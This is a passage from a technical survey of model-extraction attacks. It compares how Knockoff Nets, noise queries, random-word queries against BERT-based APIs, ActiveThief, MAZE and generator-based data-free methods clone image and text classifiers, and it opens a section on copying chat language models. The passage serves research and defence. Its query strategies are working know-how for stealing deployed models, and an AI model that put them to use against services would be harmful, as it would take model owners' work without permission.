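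*Neural Honeytrace* also reports results on Caltech256, a dataset of general objects. Knockoff Nets clones were between 0.6 and 13 points more accurate than those from the random-class attack against targets protected by five watermarking schemes. The random-class attack still reached 77% to 79% accuracy under four of the five schemes, so this family of attacks is no longer limited to small datasets. All the targets in these comparisons carried watermarks, which can interfere with copying, so the figures for unprotected models could differ.

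## Knockoff Nets and natural images unrelated to the task

A copier without any examples of the task can send unaltered photographs of other things. Correia-Silva and colleagues showed that this could work in June 2018, months before Knockoff Nets. With only images from outside the problem domain, every clone reached at least 93.7% of its target's performance. Adding images from the problem domain raised the minimum to 98.6%. Their copy of Microsoft's emotion-recognition service reached at least 97.3% of the service's performance.

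Knockoff Nets uses the same basic idea, but Orekondy and colleagues also limited the number of queries and studied which images are worth sending. They describe their method as the first to copy complex vision models accurately with fewer assumptions and minimal queries, and they do not cite Copycat CNN. The claim is fair for the number of queries, since Correia-Silva and colleagues sent about 3.4 million images and the main Knockoff Nets results need 60,000.

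### Four targets and three pools of images

The four targets classify general objects (Caltech256), birds (CUBS200), indoor scenes (Indoor67) and retina scans (Diabetic5). For each target, Orekondy and colleagues took a ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the target's own images. The number of images ranged from about 6,000 for birds to 34,100 for retina scans.

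The most common grade of disease in the retina data has 30 times as many images as the rarest, so Orekondy and colleagues gave the rarer grades more weight when training the target. This raised the target's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, according to the appendix to their preprint. They did not reweight the grades for the clone. The test set had 200 scans of each grade, so guessing at random would score 20%.

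The copier drew queries from one of three pools. Two were the public collections ImageNet and OpenImages, which Orekondy and colleagues call the "open world" setting. The third was their merged pool, which they call the "closed world" because it includes the training images of all four targets. For reference, they also trained clones on the target's own training images, labeled with the target's answers instead of the true labels.

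The clone was also a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights. This gives the copier a considerable advantage, since the network can recognise a thousand kinds of object before it sees any of the target's answers. Atli and colleagues, who later repeated the experiments, list three resources the method assumes: a pretrained network, an unlimited supply of natural images, and a target that returns all its probabilities.

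### Choosing images at random or by reward

The simpler way to choose queries is to draw images at random from the pool, without repeats. Orekondy and colleagues point out that this can waste queries, for instance by sending a bird classifier too many pictures of dogs.

Their adaptive strategy uses the target's answers to decide which images to send next. It requires a label for every image in the pool, such as its ImageNet category, but these labels need not relate to the target's classes. The copier arranges the labels in a tree. For ImageNet, Orekondy and colleagues grouped the 1,000 categories into 30 clusters of similar-looking ones, so the tree has 30 branches and 1,000 leaves. OpenImages comes with its own tree, and in the merged pool the branches are the original datasets.

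Choosing a category is then a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out by playing which slot machine pays best. Every node $z$ in the tree has a score $H_t(z)$ at step $t$. The copier starts at the root and repeatedly picks a child node until it reaches a leaf. The probability of picking a node depends on its score and those of its siblings $z'$:

$$\pi_t(z) = \frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H_t(z')}}$$

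where the sum includes $z$ itself. The copier sends four images from the chosen category, turns the target's answers into a reward $r_t$, and compares it with $\bar{r}_t$, the average reward over recent steps. It then updates the score of the chosen node $z_t$ and those of its siblings:

$$H_{t+1}(z_t) = H_t(z_t) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar{r}_t)\,(1 - \pi_t(z_t))$$

$$H_{t+1}(z') = H_t(z') - \alpha\,(r_t - \bar{r}_t)\,\pi_t(z') \quad \text{for } z' \neq z_t$$

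An above-average reward makes the chosen category more likely next time and its siblings less likely, and a below-average reward does the opposite. The step size $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times the copier has chosen the node, so updates to the scores get smaller over time.

These formulas differ from the printed ones in two places. Orekondy and colleagues' preprint omits the exponential in the denominator of the first formula, so the probabilities would not add up to one. The conference version corrects this. Both versions have a plus sign in the last formula, where the standard gradient bandit algorithm has a minus. The minus follows from the first formula, because the derivative of $\log \pi_t(z_t)$ is $1 - \pi_t(z_t)$ with respect to the chosen node's score and $-\pi_t(z')$ with respect to a sibling's.

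With a plus sign, the probabilities at a branch with two children could never change. If the chosen child had a probability of 0.8, for example, both scores would change by 0.2 times $\alpha(r_t - \bar{r}_t)$, leaving the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. With 30 equally likely children, the multiplier is 0.97 for the chosen child and only 0.03 for each of the others, so the wrong sign would make little difference. The published results therefore don't show which sign the researchers' code used.

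Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards, separately and in combination:

- The certainty reward is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. One ImageNet photograph got 0.73 for Harris's sparrow and 0.08 for the gadwall, a duck, which gives a reward of 0.65. The reasoning is that a target is most confident about the kinds of image it learned from.
- The diversity reward is higher when the target gives a class more probability than it has recently received. This stops the copier from sending images of one kind only.
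- The loss reward is the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the clone's, so it favours images that the clone still gets wrong.

The loss reward requires a clone during querying, so the copier trains one as the answers arrive. After the last query, the copier trains the clone again on the complete transfer set, and all reported accuracies come from this second round of training.

### How accurate the clones were

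The table gives the accuracies that Orekondy and colleagues report on the targets' test images, with relative accuracy in brackets. The clones in the last six rows each used 60,000 queries. The columns run from the target that shares the most classes with ImageNet to the one that shares none.

| Source of queries | Caltech256 | Indoor67 | CUBS200 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target model itself* | 78.8% | 74.9% | 76.5% | 58.1% |
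| Target's training images | 82.6% (1.05×) | 74.4% (0.99×) | 70.3% (0.92×) | 54.3% (0.93×) |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% (0.96×) | 66.5% (0.89×) | 68.0% (0.89×) | 47.7% (0.82×) |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% (0.97×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 69.7% (0.91×) | 44.6% (0.77×) |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% (0.93×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 65.6% (0.86×) | 47.0% (0.81×) |
| OpenImages, adaptive | 74.2% (0.94×) | 70.2% (0.94×) | 70.1% (0.92×) | 47.7% (0.82×) |
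| Merged pool, random | 76.6% (0.97×) | 68.3% (0.91×) | 68.3% (0.89×) | 48.9% (0.84×) |
| Merged pool, adaptive | 82.7% (1.05×) | 76.3% (1.02×) | 74.7% (0.98×) | 48.3% (0.83×) |

Clones trained on random ImageNet photographs reached 0.82 to 0.96 times the target's accuracy. For the bird classifier, the clone was only 2.3 points less accurate than one trained on the target's own bird photographs. That comparison somewhat favours ImageNet, because the copier sent 60,000 ImageNet images and the target's bird set has only about 6,000 photographs. Orekondy and colleagues also tried the earlier method of Tramèr and colleagues on these targets, and its clones did no better than guessing.

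The retina result is weaker than the 0.82× ratio makes it look, because guessing would score 20%. The target's accuracy is 38.1 points above chance and the clone's is 27.7 points above, or 73% as much. For the other three targets, guessing scores less than 2%, so subtracting chance accuracy changes their ratios very little.

A clone can also be more accurate than its target. The Caltech256 clone trained on the target's own images scored 82.6%, while the target scored 78.8%. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to soft labels, which act as a regulariser by making the clone less likely to fit its training examples too closely.

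Changing from ImageNet to OpenImages altered relative accuracy by at most 0.04×. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and diverse set of images will work, but their evidence comes from two similar collections of mostly everyday photographs.

### What the adaptive strategy gained

The adaptive strategy helped most in the closed world, where it improved accuracy by 6 to 8 points on every target except the retina classifier. It also needed fewer queries, reaching 68.3% accuracy on the birds after 10,000, while random queries took 60,000 to reach the same level.

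The copier's gains came mainly from finding the target's training data. Orekondy and colleagues recorded which categories the copier preferred over time. For about the first 2,000 steps, or 8,000 images, the copier of the bird target mostly chose pictures that overlapped with the target's training set of about 6,000. After using these up, it moved on to related categories in other datasets, such as ostriches and jaguars. A real copier would rarely have a pool that contains the owner's private data, so these gains are weak evidence of how well an attack with unrelated images would work.

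In the open world, the gains were small. With ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on Caltech256, 1.7 on the birds and 3.4 on the indoor scenes, but fell by 3.1 on the retina scans. With OpenImages, it rose by 4.5 points on the birds and by less than 1 point on the other three. Orekondy and colleagues write that the strategy improves performance consistently for all the targets, but in their table it does worse than random queries on the retina scans with two of the three pools. With only 1,000 test scans, a difference of 3 points could be due to chance. Orekondy and colleagues say the retina classifier is confident about every image it receives, so its confidence gives the copier little guidance. In a two-page summary, they call random queries a surprisingly competitive baseline.

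The experiments with different rewards help explain which images are useful. In the closed world, rewarding certainty alone worked best. Adding the other two rewards made the results slightly worse, because they lead the copier to explore when it would do better to keep sending training images. In the open world, all three rewards together worked best, though they were at most marginally better than random queries. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding uncertainty, a popular choice in active learning. This did worse than rewarding certainty, because the images that make a bird classifier uncertain mostly have nothing to do with birds.

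The learned preferences also show that some "unrelated" images are closer to the task than others. A copier using this strategy starts without knowing what the target does, but with ImageNet as the pool and birds as the task, it ended up sending many pictures of birds. Its most preferred categories included the goldfinch, house finch, junco and indigo bunting, while vine snakes and jaguars ranked somewhat lower.

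Orekondy and colleagues also found that the tree of labels halved the number of queries the copier needed to reach 50% accuracy on the birds, compared with choosing directly among all 2,129 categories in the merged pool.

Knockoff Nets also varied how much of the target's data the merged pool contained. The adaptive strategy lost at most 3 points on Caltech256 with only a tenth of the overlapping images, and random queries did about equally well at every level of overlap. This is weak evidence that random queries do not depend on hidden examples of the task, because there were few such examples to begin with. Of 60,000 images drawn at random from the full pool, only about 160 would be the bird classifier's training photographs.

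### Classes missing from the query set

A clone trained on ImageNet photographs gets few or no examples of many of the classes it has to recognise. Orekondy and colleagues therefore labelled each of the target's classes "seen" if the query pool had a matching category and "unseen" if it did not. They report that the clone did better on the seen classes but still achieved more than 70% on the unseen ones.

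That figure cannot describe the bird clone trained on random ImageNet photographs, because its overall accuracy was 68.0% and 198 of its 200 species were unseen. But the bird result is strong evidence by itself. Even if the clone got every photograph of the two shared species right, it must have got about 67.7% of the others right to reach 68.0% overall.

One of the Caltech256 classes is the cartoon character Homer Simpson, for which ImageNet has no category. Orekondy and colleagues report that the clone recognised 92% of the test pictures of him, although it had learned only from pictures of other things. The target had given some of these a high probability of being Homer Simpson, 81% in one case. To a person, the pairings of image and answer in the transfer set make little sense, but the clone's mistakes on test pictures were often understandable. For example, it classified one picture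 of Homer Simpson as Superman, with a probability of 0.42, and ranked Homer Simpson second, with 0.40.

The clone may have seen images similar to those in an "unseen" class. Orekondy and colleagues matched the categories by hand and counted a match when the names meant the same thing or when the pool's category was a type of the target's class, as a Maltese is a type of dog. They did not count a match when the pool's category was the broader one. For example, ImageNet has a single category for hummingbirds and the bird dataset has three species, so all three count as unseen. The researchers therefore call their overlap figures a soft lower bound. The clone had seen hummingbirds but had to learn from the target how to tell the three species apart.

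### Other designs and a commercial service

A copier usually does not know the target's design. Orekondy and colleagues tested how much this matters with two Caltech256 targets, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, an older network with a different structure. They tried seven clone designs against each target. The most complex designs, such as ResNet-101, produced the most accurate clones, and AlexNet, the simplest, produced the least accurate. ResNet-34 copied VGG-16 about as well as VGG-16 copied ResNet-34. They report that reasonably complex clones consistently exceeded 0.95× the target's accuracy.

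Unlike an engineer distilling a model, someone copying one does not need a smaller network and, based on these results, should choose a large one. However, all these clones started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment compared architectures without varying the pretraining.

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes the faces in a photograph. This experiment, often cited as the practical demonstration of Knockoff Nets, used only images related to the task. The service returns nothing for a picture without a face, so they sent it only faces, either from CelebA, a collection of 220,000 pictures of celebrities, or from a set of 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages. They also knew what the service's answers meant.

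The clones reached 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's accuracy. Those trained on the more varied OpenImages faces reached 0.82 on both test sets, and ResNet-34 did about as well as ResNet-101. Services of this kind charge 1 to 2 dollars per 1,000 queries, and Orekondy and colleagues put the cost of their queries at 30 dollars. They had no access to the owner's test data, so they built their own test sets from about 5,000 images, using the service's answers as labels after checking them by hand. The score therefore partly measures the clones' fidelity to the service.

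### Testing the assumptions

Atli and colleagues repeated the experiments with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and added two targets, classifiers for German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. They then changed the method's assumptions one by one. The table gives their results for different targets and clone designs, with relative accuracy in brackets. "From scratch" means the target started from random weights instead of ImageNet weights.

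| Target | Target's starting weights | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 clone | VGG-16 clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | ImageNet | 74.6% | 72.2% (0.97×) | – |
| CUBS200 | ImageNet | 77.2% | 70.9% (0.91×) | – |
| Diabetic5 | ImageNet | 71.1% | 53.5% (0.75×) | – |
| GTSRB | ImageNet | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97×) | 90.1% (0.92×) |
| GTSRB, 5 layers | From scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59×) | 56.2% (0.61×) |
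| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93×) | 82.9% (0.87×) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | From scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73×) | 64.7% (0.76×) |

The replication agrees closely with the original for the objects and the birds. The retina clone did relatively worse, with 0.75× instead of 0.82×. Atli and colleagues attribute this to a different target having labelled the queries. They also tested on 21,278 scans, whereas Orekondy and colleagues used 1,000 with equal numbers of each grade, so the retina scores are not directly comparable.

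The traffic signs are perhaps the most impressive success. ImageNet has none of the 43 classes, yet the clone of the pretrained target recognised 94.8% of the test signs. The CIFAR-10 result has held up in later work. The Knockoff Nets clone that *Neural Honeytrace* trained with TinyImageNet queries in 2025 reached 0.91×, although the target carried a watermark.

The results were much worse against the small targets that had started from random weights, the five- and nine-layer networks that Juuti and colleagues had used. Relative accuracy fell from 0.97× to 0.59× on the traffic signs and from 0.93× to 0.73× on CIFAR-10. Changing the clone from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 made little difference here, so a mismatch between two large designs is not the cause. Atli and colleagues conclude that the attack works less well when the target does not build on a pretrained model. But their small targets differed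 from the large ones in size, design and training method as well as starting weights. To separate these factors, they would have needed a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch or a small pretrained one. The attack still partly worked on the traffic signs, where the clone scored 54.5% and guessing among the 43 signs would score about 2%.

Orekondy and colleagues found that copying works across different network designs, while Atli and colleagues list a difference in design as one of the things that weaken the attack. The replication's results clarify this apparent disagreement. When both networks had started from ImageNet weights, changing the clone's design lowered its performance by about 5 points. The large losses appeared only with the small targets trained from scratch.

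The choice of query images mattered even more. When Atli and colleagues used the retina scans to query the other four pretrained targets, the clones were 3.9% to 41.9% accurate, compared with 70.9% to 94.8% for those trained on ImageNet. The retina collection is large, with more than 85,000 training images, including altered copies the researchers added to balance the grades. But its images all look much the same, so a classifier of birds or traffic signs probably gives only a narrow range of outputs for them. The result fits Orekondy and colleagues' conclusion that the query set should be diverse as well as large.

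Even a diverse query set can cover some classes poorly. Atli and colleagues counted the CIFAR-10 target's answers to the ImageNet photographs and found that "deer" and "horse" came up less often than the other classes. The clone was also least accurate on these two. It recognised 79% of horses and 84% of deer, while the target recognised 96% and 95%. For the other eight classes, the clone stayed within 7 percentage points of the target. Atli and colleagues suggest that a copier could add more images for the classes that rarely come up, or discard some of the queries that the target answered with little confidence.

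They also describe how an owner could detect and reject queries that do not resemble the training data. A copier with images from the task could evade this defence.

### Two findings on hard labels

Both groups tested what happens when the target returns only its top class (a hard label). Orekondy and colleagues found that the Caltech256 clone kept between 0.76 and 0.84 of its "original performance", and concluded that less informative answers hardly hinder the copier. Atli and colleagues reported 0.56× for Caltech256 and 0.23× for the birds, and considered hard labels a serious limitation of the attack.

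The two sets of figures use different baselines. Atli and colleagues divide the clone's accuracy by the target's. Orekondy and colleagues use an "original performance" that they do not define, but it must be the accuracy of a clone trained on soft labels. When the target rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the clone kept 0.99 of the original performance. This cannot be a share of the target's accuracy, because even a clone with the full probabilities and more queries reached only 0.96 of the target's accuracy.

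Dividing each hard-label accuracy by the corresponding soft-label accuracy converts Atli and colleagues' results to the same baseline, as in the last column below.

| Target | Classes | Clone with soft labels | Clone with hard labels | Hard divided by soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99 |
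| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92 |

Orekondy and colleagues report hard-label results only for Caltech256, so only that result can be compared directly. With hard labels, the clone kept 61% of its soft-label accuracy in the replication and 76% to 84% in the original. The results therefore do disagree, but by less than it appears from the published figures.

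The remaining gap is hard to explain because the soft-label clones in this table also differ from those in Atli and colleagues' main experiment, although the targets are the same. The bird clone scored 54.8% here and 70.9% in the main experiment, and the CIFAR-10 clone scored 71.1% and 88.2%, while the retina clone did better here. Atli and colleagues do not explain these differences. Comparing hard labels from this table with soft labels from the main experiment would therefore exaggerate the effect of hard labels.

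Atli and colleagues argue that the loss depends on the number of classes, since a single class name leaves out more when there are 200 classes than when there are five. The two targets with the most classes had the largest losses, but the other three fit the pattern less well. The traffic-sign clone lost less than 1 point with 43 classes, while the CIFAR-10 clone lost 17.5 points with ten, which Atli and colleagues still count as a low loss.

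Many commercial services return several top classes with their scores. Atli and colleagues mention one that returned ten and another that returned up to 20, out of more than 10,000 possible labels, and expect the attack to work less well against them. Orekondy and colleagues' results for Caltech256 are more favourable to the copier. The clone kept 0.91 of its soft-label accuracy when given the top two classes and their probabilities, and 0.96 when given the top five. However, five classes out of 256 is a larger share than 20 out of 10,000, and neither group tested a target with that many labels.

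## Random noise, nonsense text and generated queries

Random noise lacks the edges, textures and objects that even unrelated photographs contain, and Papernot and colleagues found that clones trained on a target's answers to noise failed to learn. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, showed that noise can be enough for some targets if the copier has every other advantage. Their copier received soft labels, knew the target's design (a small convolutional network) and had no limit on queries.

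### Noise images

Roberts and colleagues sent each target 600,000 images of random black and white pixels, in ten equal batches. Within a batch, each pixel had the same probability of being white, independently of its neighbours. This probability ranged from 1% to 91% across the batches. All four targets sorted 28 × 28 greyscale images into ten classes.

*MAZE* includes a similar test, using uniformly random pixel values and a copier who did not know the target's design. Three of the four target models classified colour images.

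| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Black and white noise, design known* | | |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| Letters (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% |
| *Uniform noise, design unknown* | | |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 77.7% |
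| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 18.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 10.0% |

Guessing would score about 10% on every task except the traffic signs, where it would score about 2%. The clone therefore learned nothing useful about CIFAR-10 or the letters from noise, but it learned a good deal about digits.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) also copied a house-number classifier with random inputs, and the copy reached over 84% accuracy. They suggest that reading digits is an easier task for a network. The letters are a problem for this explanation, since they have the same format and number of classes as the digits.

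Another possible explanation is that a target assigns nearly all noise to a few classes, so the clone rarely sees the others. This fits the clothing results, where the target labelled only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers. The clone mistook most shoes for sandals, even though Roberts and colleagues had given rare classes extra weight in training. But the letter classifier spread its labels more evenly than the other three targets, with at least 3,950 images in every class, and its clone still predicted the same letter for the vast majority of test pictures.

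The type of noise also made a large difference to the clones' accuracy. In a shorter test on MNIST with 60,000 images, clones reached 11.7% accuracy with uniform noise, 68.8% with normally distributed noise and 76.6% with black and white pixels. Images from the Ising model, in which neighbouring pixels tend to agree, produced a clone with 98.0% accuracy, higher than the main experiment achieved with ten times as many images. Roberts and colleagues attribute the Ising result to spatial correlation, which real pictures have and independent pixels lack.

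### Random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, sent strings of random words to targets built on BERT, a language network that Google pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text by having it predict hidden words. To adapt BERT to a task, an engineer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network further on labelled examples. The copier adapted BERT in the same way, but used the target's answers as labels.

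Krishna and colleagues drew the words from Wikipedia's vocabulary. For comparison, they also built queries from real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. In the main experiment, the copier sent as many queries as the target had training examples.

| Task | Queries | Target | Clone, random words | Clone, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
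| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 76.1% | – | 66.8% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the given and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. With ten times as many queries, the SQuAD clones' scores rose to 85.8 for random words and 89.4 for Wikipedia text. The estimated costs for the three tasks on which random words worked ranged from $62 to $388.

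On the yes-or-no questions, training on random words failed to converge. Even the Wikipedia clone did little better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 62.1%. Krishna and colleagues suggest either that a single yes or no carries too little information for such a complex task, or that the target was too inaccurate to learn from.

The random queries still had some structure. For MNLI, the copier made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three words. For SQuAD, the copier built each question from words in the random paragraph, put a question word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. Krishna and colleagues found that random words alone were not enough for these tasks, so the copier had to know what the target did and what its inputs normally looked like.

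The answers to nonsense questions were partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random starting values. The targets' answers agreed with an average F1 of 90.4 on real test questions but only 41.2 on random ones. Queries on which all five agreed were better for training a clone, but a real attacker has only one target and could not select them this way. People could not make much sense of the random questions either. Three annotators gave exactly the targets' answer to 22% of the random questions on which the targets agreed, but answered 77% of real questions correctly.

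### Why the clone needed pretraining

The BERT clones had been pretrained on English text before they were trained on the target's answers. To measure how much this pretraining helped, Krishna and colleagues replaced BERT with QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million parameters whose only pretrained part was its word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words).

QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real SQuAD questions, 55.9 with random words, and 58.9 with Wikipedia text. Its small size therefore does not fully explain its low scores with the last two. Replacing real questions with Wikipedia queries lowered QANet's score by about 21 points, while the BERT clone trained on Wikipedia queries scored only 4.5 points below its target. Without the word vectors, QANet's score with random words fell to 43.2.

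Starting from a better pretrained network than the target's improved the copy further. XLNet, which outperforms BERT on many language tasks, scored 80.9 with random words and 89.2 with Wikipedia text, even though it learned from a BERT model's answers. Krishna and colleagues conclude that choosing the strongest available pretrained model matters more for copiers than matching the target's design.

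### One public collection for several targets

Choosing new queries for each target takes effort and usually some knowledge of the task. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead used one unlabelled "thief dataset" of 120,000 reduced-size ImageNet photographs to copy three image classifiers, and another of 89,000 pieces of Wikipedia text to copy three text classifiers. The targets returned only hard labels, and each clone had the same basic design as its target.

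The table shows fidelity on the targets' test data for the complete thief dataset and for 100,000 random inputs (uniform noise for the image targets and random words for the text targets).

| Target's task | Classes | Thief dataset | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 98.5% | 20.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 85.0% | 10.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 93.7% | 45.5% |
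| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 2 | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 2 | 86.4% | 53.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 90.1% | 35.5% |

Random words did much worse here on two of the three text tasks than against the BERT targets. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding, because Pal and colleagues' text clones had no pretraining, not even pretrained word vectors. But the targets also differed, and the random queries had no structure suited to the task. On single-sentence film reviews, random words worked fairly well even without pretraining, perhaps because a single word such as "dull" often decides the sentiment.

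Pal and colleagues also used active learning to send only part of the collection. After each round of queries, the copier trained a clone and used it to choose the next batch. One strategy picked inputs whose predicted probabilities differed most from those already collected, and another picked inputs close to the clone's class boundaries. With 30,000 queries, the best strategy for each task beat random selection by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. As in Knockoff Nets, the gain over random selection from a diverse collection was small.

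### When the query set is too far from the task

Pal and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 as the thief dataset, but it consistently worked less well than ImageNet. Truong and colleagues tested the choice of dataset more directly by copying a CIFAR-10 target that was 95.5% accurate. The clone reached 93.5% accuracy with queries from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same larger image collection, but at most 66.6% with house numbers from SVHN and at most 37.2% with MNIST digits.

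They then blended the target's kind of images with unrelated ones. For an image $x_t$ from CIFAR-10 and an image $x_s$ from SVHN or MNIST, the query was

$$x = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

The copier sends a normal CIFAR-10 picture at $\lambda = 0$, a picture of digits at $\lambda = 1$, and the two superimposed at values in between. The clone's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased. Truong and colleagues conclude that similarity to the training data appears critical for copying models that perform complex tasks.

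The blending test supports this only in part. An image that blends a dog with a house number is unlike those in a moderately related dataset. SVHN and MNIST also consist entirely of digits, so they are narrow as well as distant, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. *MAZE* suggests that distance is not the whole explanation. In its experiments, CIFAR-10 pictures copied a house-number classifier with a relative accuracy of 0.97×, much better than in the reverse direction, although the distance between the two datasets is the same either way. The variety of the queries or the difficulty of the task could explain the difference.

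### Training a generator to find disagreements

If no suitable dataset exists, the copier can train a network to produce the queries. *MAZE* and *Data-Free Model Extraction* developed this approach at about the same time. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the copier sends the image to both the target $T$ and the clone $C$. The copier then adjusts the clone to reduce the disagreement between their answers, and the generator to increase it:

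$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(G(z)),\,C(G(z)))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the disagreement and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random inputs to the generator. The objective rewards images that the clone still gets wrong, whether or not they look real.

Training the clone is straightforward, but improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement changes when the image changes. That depends on the target's internal calculations, which the copier cannot see. The copier therefore estimates the gradient from extra queries. Write $f(x)$ for the disagreement on image $x$, which has $d$ values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture). The copier picks $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length one, takes a tiny step $\varepsilon$ in each and calculates

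$$\hat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x+\varepsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

Suppose the disagreement is 0.5000 at $x$ and 0.5002 after a step of 0.001 along $u$. The slope in that direction is 0.2, so the estimate points along $u$. If the disagreement had fallen, the estimate would point the opposite way. The factor $d$ compensates for the small part of the gradient that one random direction captures on average. This method is a form of finite differences, but it needs far fewer queries than changing every pixel value separately, which would take more than 3,000 per image. The copier then uses ordinary backpropagation to turn the estimate for the image into changes to the generator's parameters.

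Very rough gradient estimates are enough. Truong and colleagues normally estimated the gradient along a single direction, which needs two queries per image, and reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries. With ten directions, they needed 20 million queries to reach the same accuracy, because only 31% of the queries went directly into training the clone, compared with 71% before. But the sign of the estimate matters. When they reversed it at random half the time, the clone's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

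*MAZE* measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Truong and colleagues argue that its gradients shrink as the clone approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. They instead add up the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores. The target returns only probabilities, so they take the logarithm of each and subtract the average of the logarithms. This recovers the raw scores almost exactly because the raw scores average close to zero. With 20 million queries, the change raised the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%, or 0.92× the target's. On house numbers, the clone reached 95.2%, or 0.99× the target's accuracy, with 2 million queries.

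*MAZE* reports relative accuracies of 0.91× to 0.99× on four tasks with 30 million queries, including 0.97× on CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 result. They reached 0.48× at best, and report that the original researchers declined to share their code. The success of their own attack shows that the general approach works, but the 0.97× result needs independent confirmation.

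Plain noise, by contrast, produced a CIFAR-10 clone no better than guessing. The generator also starts without any data, but it uses the target's answers to adjust its queries. This adjustment accounts for much of the 20 million queries, a total that is 200 times the number of photographs that Atli and colleagues sent and excludes the queries used to find good training settings.

### Searching a generator that already knows pictures

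A new generator at first produces noise, so its early queries reveal little. Thesia and Suthar (2026) avoid this in *DiMEx* by using Stable Diffusion, which has already learned to turn a compact code of 16,384 numbers into a realistic picture. They leave Stable Diffusion unchanged and search for useful codes.

The copier searches for pictures that make the target uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities, which is highest when every class is equally likely. It uses a statistical model to predict the entropy for untried codes and choose the next one. To keep this manageable, the copier searches a much smaller space and converts each point into a full code with a fixed random matrix. It then sends the target a group of slightly different pictures around each chosen code, so that the clone learns how the target's answers change nearby.

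With 2,000 queries and hard labels, Thesia and Suthar report 52.1% fidelity on house numbers for their method, compared with 45.2% for Knockoff Nets and 35.6% for Truong and colleagues' method. After 100,000 queries, Thesia and Suthar's method was slightly behind Truong and colleagues', at 92.4% compared with 94.1%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. A hard label has no entropy to measure, so the search as described cannot work in the hard-label setting, where Thesia and Suthar report their main result. They also report that Truong and colleagues' method reached 85.2% fidelity on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries, but Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million to reach 85% accuracy. The target models differ, since Thesia and Suthar's started from ImageNet weights, but Thesia and Suthar do not explain the hundredfold reduction in queries.

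It is also doubtful whether the queries are still unrelated to the task. Thesia and Suthar describe their pictures for the house-number target as "digit-like" from the first query. If that is typical, the copier is sending queries close to natural data related to the task. The method is data-free only in the sense that the copier collects no images. Thesia and Suthar show examples but do not measure how often the pictures resemble task data, so their results are little help in judging how well unrelated queries work.

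### Prompts for copying language models

Work on large language models has mostly stopped using nonsense text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of copying a chat model that returns only text. Four take their prompts directly from a pool built from twelve public datasets, which include real chatbot conversations, mathematics problems, trivia, and questions about science and everyday situations. A fifth puts prompts from the pool into templates. The sixth starts from three questions and expands them into nearly 1,000 using templates and follow-up questions.

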